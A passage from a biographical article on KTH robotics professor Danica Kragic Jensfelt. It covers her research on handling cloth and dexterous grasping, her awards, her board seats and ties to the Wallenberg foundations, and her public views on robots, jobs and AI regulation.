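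KTH's *EU ERC BIRD* attributes the difficulty to "appropriate representation or parameterization", meaning the numbers the computer uses to describe the situation. Six numbers, three for position and three for orientation, are enough to locate a rigid cup of known shape. A shirt has no such short description. If the computer modelled the cloth as, say, a grid of 50 by 50 points, it would need 7,500 numbers, and most of them wouldn't help it decide where to take hold. A better representation might record only where the corners are, which layer is on top and which edge the robot is holding.

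The project's goal was to find compact descriptions that cover geometric, topological and physical properties. For a shirt button, the geometric properties are the positions of the button and buttonhole. The topological property is that the buttonhole is an opening the button has to pass through, which remains true however the cloth is crumpled. The physical properties are how far the fabric bends or stretches when a finger pushes it.

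A robot can get this information from a model that engineers write or from one it learns from data. A written model needs values such as the fabric's stiffness, which a robot in someone's home will not have for every garment, while a learned one needs many examples and may fail on a garment unlike any of them. BIRD was to combine the two approaches and test the results on tasks that use two arms and several senses.

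The emphasis on topology came from FLEXBOT and TOMSY. According to the FLEXBOT description on CORDIS, existing methods were flawed because they treated movement planning as a purely geometrical problem and left out uncertainty. The project used topological descriptions to understand human hand movements on video, control robot hands, and plan whole tasks.

CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* for FLEXBOT also described the sensing and dexterity of robot hands and prostheses as "extremely limited" compared with those of people. Prostheses commonly had only one degree of freedom, which allows little more than opening and closing. These limits are a reason to doubt that representation is the whole problem, because a good description of a shirt is of limited use if the fingers cannot feel the edge of the cloth. KTH dates BIRD to 2020 to 2025, and CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, which covers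 the work up to August 2023, still lists the new representations as the main objective.

### Prizes and honorary doctorates

Her early honours were for research, while several later ones also recognised her public role. Lappeenranta University of Technology in Finland, one of her partners in GRASP, gave her an honorary doctorate in 2012.

She became an IEEE Fellow on 1 January 2016. The IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *2016 IEEE RAS Fellow Class Announced*, from December 2015, names her among nine new fellows whom the society had evaluated itself. Her one-line citation is for vision-based systems and object manipulation, a line of work she began with her thesis.

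TechSverige, the trade association of the Swedish technology industry, gives the AI Swede of the Year award to whoever has done most to advance AI in Sweden and bring it to public attention. TechSverige's *Danica Kragic Jensfelt is AI Swede of the Year* (2021) lists the jury's reasons for choosing her, beginning with her research and including her leadership, her "heavy board assignments", her work between universities and industry, and her ability to show people how technology can improve their lives. The jury included members from Ericsson, Microsoft and the City of Stockholm.

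The University of Rijeka gave her an honorary doctorate on 17 May 2023, after the engineering faculty where she had studied proposed her. The university cited her work in science, teaching, economic and public activities, gender equality and the popularisation of science. She appears to be the only woman among the 14 people listed in the university's *Honorary Doctorates*.

In November 2025 she received the Per Uddén Scholarship from the Promobilia Foundation, which supports technical aids for people with disabilities. Uddén, a doctor and inventor, founded Promobilia and the wheelchair maker Permobil. According to KTH (2025), the foundation honoured her for robotics that can make disabled people more independent. The award came with long-term support for a project on what humanoid robots can realistically do in the home.

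### The machine-learning side of WASP

KAW also finances the Wallenberg AI, Autonomous Systems and Software Program (WASP), a national research programme. When the foundation decided to put one billion kronor into AI research within WASP, the programme divided the work into two parts. Kragic Jensfelt led the larger part, on machine learning, deep learning and explainable AI, which aims to let people understand how a system reaches its results. Johan Håstad, a KTH professor of theoretical computer science, led the part on the mathematics behind AI, according to Electronic Specifier's *Billion investment in research on artificial intelligence*.

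The billion was for a national programme and is separate from her own grants. Her task was to coordinate research in a field much wider than robotics. The later CV dates this role from 2018, the year she stepped down as director of CAS, and lists her as scientific coordinator of the "AI/MLX" track and co-director. By April 2024 she was WASP's co-director for external relations. She is also a member of WASP's board of directors.

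### Company boards

Kragic Jensfelt joined the boards of FAM in 2016, Saab in 2017 and the clothing company H&M in 2019. FAM is a holding company that belongs to the Wallenberg foundations. Saab makes military aircraft, weapons, sensors and submarines.

She still sits on the boards of the two listed companies, Saab and H&M. Saab's shareholders re-elected her on 1 April 2026 and set the fee for an ordinary board member at 890,000 kronor (Saab, 2026). H&M's shareholders re-elected her on 5 May, with a fee of 900,000 kronor (H&M Group, *Information from the 2026 AGM of H & M Hennes & Mauritz*, 2026). Together, the fees come to 1.79 million kronor a year, before any payment for committee work.

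Her seat at FAM is less certain. The company is privately owned, and the latest dated source for her membership is TechSverige's 2021 announcement.

Of the three companies, H&M is the most obviously connected to her research on soft objects. In the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation's article *Robots interacting with people*, she mentions businesses that receive bags of clothes for resale as possible partners for her group. The article names no company, but the H&M group includes Sellpy, which sells second-hand clothes.

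She has also served on the board of the Institute for Futures Studies, a public research body. The Swedish government appointed her, according to the institute's *We welcome Jesper Strömbäck och Danica Kragic Jensfelt to our board*, and the 2017 CV lists the seat from 2014.

### Several roles around the Wallenberg foundations

Kragic Jensfelt has received money from the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation (KAW), advised it and sat on the board of a company that the foundation partly owns. Her later CV lists a seat on KAW's scientific committee from 2011, with no end date. Her 2017 CV lists it as the "Evaluation Committee", which suggests that it assesses applications.

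KAW awarded her the project grant of 18.6 million kronor in 2014. The Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation's *Teaching robots to make better decisions* lists her as principal investigator and Dimos Dimarogonas, Aaron Bobick and Florian Pokorny as co-investigators. She received that grant and became a Wallenberg Scholar during the years for which her CVs list the committee seat. The last entries in the later CV predate the 2024 extension, so it is unclear whether she was still on the committee by then.

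KAW and two other Wallenberg foundations own FAM through Wallenberg Investments AB, according to the *Membership Directory* of SIBC, a business association. In *Our strategy as a long-term owner* (2025), FAM describes its ultimate purpose as helping the foundations to support basic research and education in Sweden. Its dividends add to the money that the foundations can give away. As a board member, she therefore helped to oversee a company whose profits contribute to research grants, including some of the kind she has received.

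Some people hold positions in several of these organisations. Marcus Wallenberg chairs FAM, Saab and IVA and is vice chairman of KAW, according to Patricia Industries' *Marcus Wallenberg*. Anders Ynnerman chairs WASP's board and sits on Saab's with Kragic Jensfelt. H&M is outside this network, since its main owner is the Persson family.

Overlaps like these are hard to avoid in a country with few specialists in each field and one very large private research funder. Funders commonly require committee members to step aside when their own applications are considered. Her CVs do not describe KAW's rules or list the applications she assessed, and the dates alone do not show that she took part in any decision about her own grants.

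## Present post, current research and public views on AI

Kragic Jensfelt is professor of computer science at KTH and head of its division of Collaborative Autonomous Systems. The university's staff directory, KTH's *Collaborative autonomous systems*, gives her this title and lists 20 people in the division, including ten doctoral students and four postdocs. But a KTH page for the research centre Digital Futures lists her as head of a different division, Robotics, Perception and Learning (RPL). RPL's own page, KTH's *Faculty*, names Patric Jensfelt as its head and lists her only as a faculty member, and the staff list in KTH's *Division of Robotics, Perception and Learning* omits her.

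The directory is the better evidence because it matches RPL's pages on who runs each division. It also seems fairly recent. An older copy, KTH's *COLLABORATIVE AUTONOMOUS SYSTEMS*, gives her the same title but still lists Jens Lundell, who had moved to the University of Turku by June 2026. The two divisions remain close, and she still gives RPL as her affiliation on research papers.

She also sits on the board of ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, and is one of its fellows, according to ELLIS's *Meet the Board* (2025). That biography and her KTH profile both call her director of CAS. Both also place her at the School of Computer Science and Communication, while KTH now lists her school as Electrical Engineering and Computer Science. The same phrases appear in her 2017 CV, so the biographies have probably copied an old text. According to her later CV, the directorship ended in 2018,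 and nothing suggests that she returned to it. The old centre and the new division are also easy to confuse because they have the same initials.

### Why soft objects are difficult

Much of her research concerns deformable objects, and it continues the search for compact descriptions she pursued in BIRD. Cloth is harder to describe and predict than a rigid object. When a robot lifts one corner of a shirt, how the rest moves depends on the fabric and on how the shirt was lying, and the folds may hide the part the robot needs to grasp next.

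The goal is also harder to define. In the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation's article on her work, Kragic Jensfelt explains that a robot folding laundry first has to smooth out the cloth. Then someone has to decide whether the folded garment should be as small as possible or free of creases. People fold clothes differently, so the robot has to adapt. KTH's *Publications by Danica Kragic Jensfelt* lists a 2026 paper on matching a robot's learned movements to people's preferences when it handles deformable objects.

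A bag adds another problem, because its contents are hidden until the robot opens it. Food varies too. As she puts it, no two stalks of broccoli are identical. She wants robots to open bags of second-hand clothes, check the contents, put the garments on a mannequin and photograph them, or to pack vegetables and sushi into boxes. Her group develops methods for robots already on the market rather than building its own, and she wants to turn some of these methods into products that companies can test.

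### Learning from demonstration

Engineers cannot write a rule for every way a shirt might lie on a table, so the group has robots learn from people. In one method, a person guides the robot's arm through the task by hand while sensors record positions and forces. In another, the person wears a virtual reality headset and moves the robot's arms with hand controls. Both methods produce examples that pair sensor measurements with the robot's next action. A neural network learns from these examples to predict the action from the measurements. Researchers call the trained network a policy.

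Demonstrations mostly show a task going well, so a small error can put the robot in a position that none of them covered. Its next prediction is then likely to be worse, and the errors build up. More demonstrations help, but people have to spend time producing them.

Kragic Jensfelt and her co-authors tried to avoid some of that work in *Grasp as You Dream* (2026). They had an AI model generate videos of people handling objects, and used the videos to work out how a robot should grasp the same things. More than 70 percent of the grasps succeeded, with both a two-finger gripper and a four-finger hand. They also used 50 demonstrations produced this way to train policies for pulling a tissue out of a box and picking up a bottle. The videos were less reliable for longer tasks, where they often showed physically impossible movements after the grasp.

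A vision-language-action model is a policy that also takes instructions in ordinary words. Given camera images and a request such as "put the cup in the sink", it produces movements for the robot. Developers usually start with a model trained on large collections of images and text, which already contains much information about cups and sinks, and train it further on recorded robot movements. People can then ask a robot for something nobody programmed it to do. The robot data still matter because text and pictures contain little about how hard to squeeze a cup.

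### Three objects in one hand

In *MoDex* (2026), Lu, Liu and colleagues asked whether robots make full use of hands with several fingers. Kragic Jensfelt is one of the six authors, and Haofei Lu is a doctoral student in her division. Most methods use the whole hand to hold one object and rarely do better than a simple two-jaw gripper. A person can hold a key against the palm and still pick up a coin with thumb and forefinger. Lu and colleagues wanted a robot to pick up objects one after another without dropping the earlier ones.

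They used an arm with seven joints and a four-finger hand with 16 joints that can hold at most three objects. The policy receives the joint angles, a partial 3D image of the scene, a four-digit code for which fingers to use, and a record of the codes used for earlier objects. The code 1100, for example, means thumb and index finger. The idea of describing a grasp by the parts of the hand that press against each other comes from the GRASP taxonomy, which Kragic Jensfelt co-wrote ten years earlier.

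MoDex is a diffusion policy, based on the same technique as many image generators. In training, the computer takes a demonstrated sequence of movements A, adds random noise ε, and has the network estimate the noise. Training reduces the error

‖ε − ε̂(A + ε, o, k)‖²

where ε̂ is the network's estimate, o is everything the policy receives about the scene and the hand, and k is the step in the process. To produce a movement, the computer starts from pure noise and removes the estimated noise step by step until a usable sequence is left. The robot carries out the first part of the sequence, takes new measurements and repeats the process. This is still a loop of seeing and correcting, as in Kragic Jensfelt's thesis, but the network has replaced the control formula.

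A program generated these grasps without human demonstrations. It positioned a simulated hand according to simple rules, closed it and lifted, and the researchers kept the 1,681 attempts that worked. The objects were 15 spheres, cylinders and boxes. The researchers then trained the policy in simulation by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for lifting a new object while keeping hold of the others and penalising it for hitting the table or moving idle fingers.

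| Policy | First object | Second object | Third object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, before practice | 57.1% | 50.0% | 42.1% |
| Simulation, after practice | 75.0% | 49.6% | 45.0% |
| Real robot, before practice | 40.0% | 20.0% | 6.7% |
| Real robot, after practice | 57.8% | 26.7% | 20.0% |

An attempt counted as a success if the robot lifted the new object at least 10 centimetres and kept the earlier ones in its hand. The finished MoDex averaged a 56.5 percent success rate over the three stages in simulation, compared with 30.6 percent for a different kind of network trained by imitation. The group's 2025 method, which chose hand poses and left the movement to a separate planner, averaged less than 1 percent, even though it received the complete shape of each object.

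Lu and colleagues write that practice improved the results at every stage, but in simulation it made no difference for the second object. They also call the drop from simulation to the real robot modest, but a fall from 45 to 20 percent is more than modest. Each simulated trial for the second or third object started with the earlier objects already in the hand. If the stages are independent, the chance of picking up all three from an empty hand is about 17 percent.

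The tests on the real robot used five objects, four of which had not appeared in training. The order of the objects and the choice of fingers came from Google's AI model Gemini, because MoDex does not determine them. The percentages for the third object correspond to three successes in 45 tries before practice and nine in 45 after, so that comparison depends on very few cases.

In one failed attempt the object slipped out of the hand, and in another the hand did not close tightly enough. The policy receives no touch readings, although Kragic Jensfelt's group had shown in 2011 that touch can reveal an unstable grasp before the robot lifts the object. MoDex also cannot shift an object within the hand, as people do when they pinch a pen off a table and then adjust it to grip it more firmly.

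### Humanoid robots in the home

In April 2025, KTH's *Humanoid robots of the future in the service of humans* presented her plan for a "world-leading laboratory for humanoid robots". The laboratory would study how people and humanoids interact and which tasks the robots can usefully perform. According to KTH, Sweden had no established research in the area. Luleå University of Technology was also starting, and had invested in four humanoids, according to AlphaGalileo's *Intelligent humanoids next step for robotics researchers*, published the same month.

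KTH's *Robotic Partners for Life* describes a laboratory with two humanoid robots, made by Rainbow and Unitree, and a plan to expand to as many as five. The money comes from the Promobilia Foundation, which gave Kragic Jensfelt the Per Uddén Scholarship in 2025 and is funding SAInt (Situated Agentic Interaction), a five-year project on how humanoids could help older people and people with disabilities at home.

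Kragic Jensfelt leads the part on perception. Her group will combine data from several sensors into a 3D model of the room and track in real time what the person in it is doing. In a kitchen, for instance, the robot should register that someone has put down the knife before it reaches for the chopping board. Joakim Gustafson, a professor of speech technology, is responsible for conversation, and Noémie Jaquier, an assistant professor of robot learning, is responsible for safe movement close to people.

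The researchers have planned five roles for the robot, in order of increasing difficulty. It first watches a person do a task, then asks the person to repeat or explain steps. Next it guides someone through a fixed plan, then adjusts its instructions to what the person is doing. The person and the robot divide the work only in the last role. This order makes sense because the robot can be useful as an instructor before its hands are good enough for cooking.

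KTH introduced the project to invited guests in May 2026. According to KTH's *Robots to be tested in the home* (2026), the study focuses on older people with mobility difficulties, people with cognitive impairments and people with autism. Tests begin in a laboratory with a simulated home, and the researchers hope to continue in real surroundings. They want to find out what a robot can do and how its appearance and movements affect people's sense of security. Kragic Jensfelt posed the basic question: "Is the technology ready for humans, and are humans ready for the technology?"

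The promises on the project's website include round-the-clock support between carers' visits. Kragic Jensfelt was more cautious when KTH asked her in November 2025 what the research would have achieved in people's homes in ten years. She said it would give a clearer picture of what humanoids can realistically contribute and what problems arise.

### Robots, jobs and care

Kragic Jensfelt has discussed the social effects of robots in interviews since about 2013. In a KTH text from around that year, republished by Innovation Toronto, she doubted that robots would turn against people. She expected them to do housework and perhaps operate buses or work in restaurants, and she expected the robot industry to create new jobs.

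By January 2015 she thought robots taking over factory jobs was a much more important issue than AI taking over, as she told Asaro and Šabanović. She worried about people with practical skills but little formal education, who might be hard to retrain. She suggested taxing companies on how much they produce instead of how many people they employ. The state could then spend the money on education, or make it possible for people to work less, perhaps four hours a day, which she would welcome.

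Suppose two factories each produce goods worth 100 million kronor a year, one with 100 employees and the other with ten employees and many robots. If wages are equal, a payroll tax raises ten times as much from the first factory, while a tax on output raises the same amount from both. She mentioned the idea only in passing and did not discuss rates or how to measure output. A tax on sales would be hard on businesses with thin margins, such as food shops. Sweden also already taxes profits and consumption, so replacing workers with robots does not eliminate all tax revenue. In 2022 she told Yachts Croatia that tax and education systems were changing slowly.

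In the 2015 interview she also answered the common objection that people want a human being to look after them. She thought this was partly a misunderstanding, because nobody intended to remove the humans. A robot could fetch medicine and food so that a nurse had more time to sit with patients. With an ageing population and fewer births, she said, there would be too few carers anyway. Whether patients would get more attention depends on the employer, however, because a hospital could use the time saved to employ fewer nurses instead.

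She repeated the argument to IEEE Spectrum in 2017, giving the examples of robots that change bed linen and help patients out of bed. She also wanted robots to take over dirty, dull or dangerous jobs, such as mining, and to work alongside teachers in classrooms.

### Fear, responsibility and regulation

Around 2018 she emphasised responsibility, complaining to SKF Evolution that "we push for the development of technology and then don't take responsibility". But she also thought that users should understand what they buy, and suggested that they might need a certificate for AI, much as drivers need a licence. Her example was a robot lawnmower that someone hacks and sends over the neighbour's cat. This illustrates unclear liability well but supports certificates less well, since even a trained owner can do little about a security flaw that the manufacturer left in the software.

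In the 2022 interview she attributed people's fear of AI to instinct, because humans have survived by being cautious about anything unfamiliar, and to fiction, where she estimated that robots are the villains more than 90 percent of the time. She also said that there were no experiments yet to show whether relationships between people and machines do good or harm. Since a ban on developing AI would be very difficult, she wanted people in every sector to learn its advantages and drawbacks, and she thought schools had too few staff who could teach children about AI.

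KTH's 2025 page on the humanoid laboratory states that robots will act "as assistants, not as replacements". Kragic Jensfelt has used similar wording. In 2017 she spoke of using robots alongside humans, not instead of them, and at the SAInt presentation in 2026 she said, "They should be a complement".

Her clearest recent comments on regulation are in *Voting rights are not for robots*, a May 2026 KTH interview about technology and democracy. She said she does not believe that robots will take over or get the vote, and compared them to tools such as phones, cars and bicycles. They could help people get to a polling station or take in information, but a malevolent state could use them for surveillance and to spread fake news. She also said that large laboratories and financial interests can lead to unforeseen consequences and great harm, "and that is when regulation becomes important". She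 did not propose any particular rules.

She had earlier told SKF Evolution that she imagined robots as mediators that could say what is right or wrong without any personal values. In 2026 she warned that robots which copy or generalise from human or political behaviour may pick up its irregularities. This is a serious difficulty for her earlier idea, particularly if the robot mediator has learned from people.

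These comments from 2025 and 2026 all come from KTH's own website. There is no known newspaper interview from those years in which she discusses AI risk or regulation. She does not mention autonomous weapons in any of the interviews described here, and her seat on Saab's board is not evidence that she supports or opposes them.
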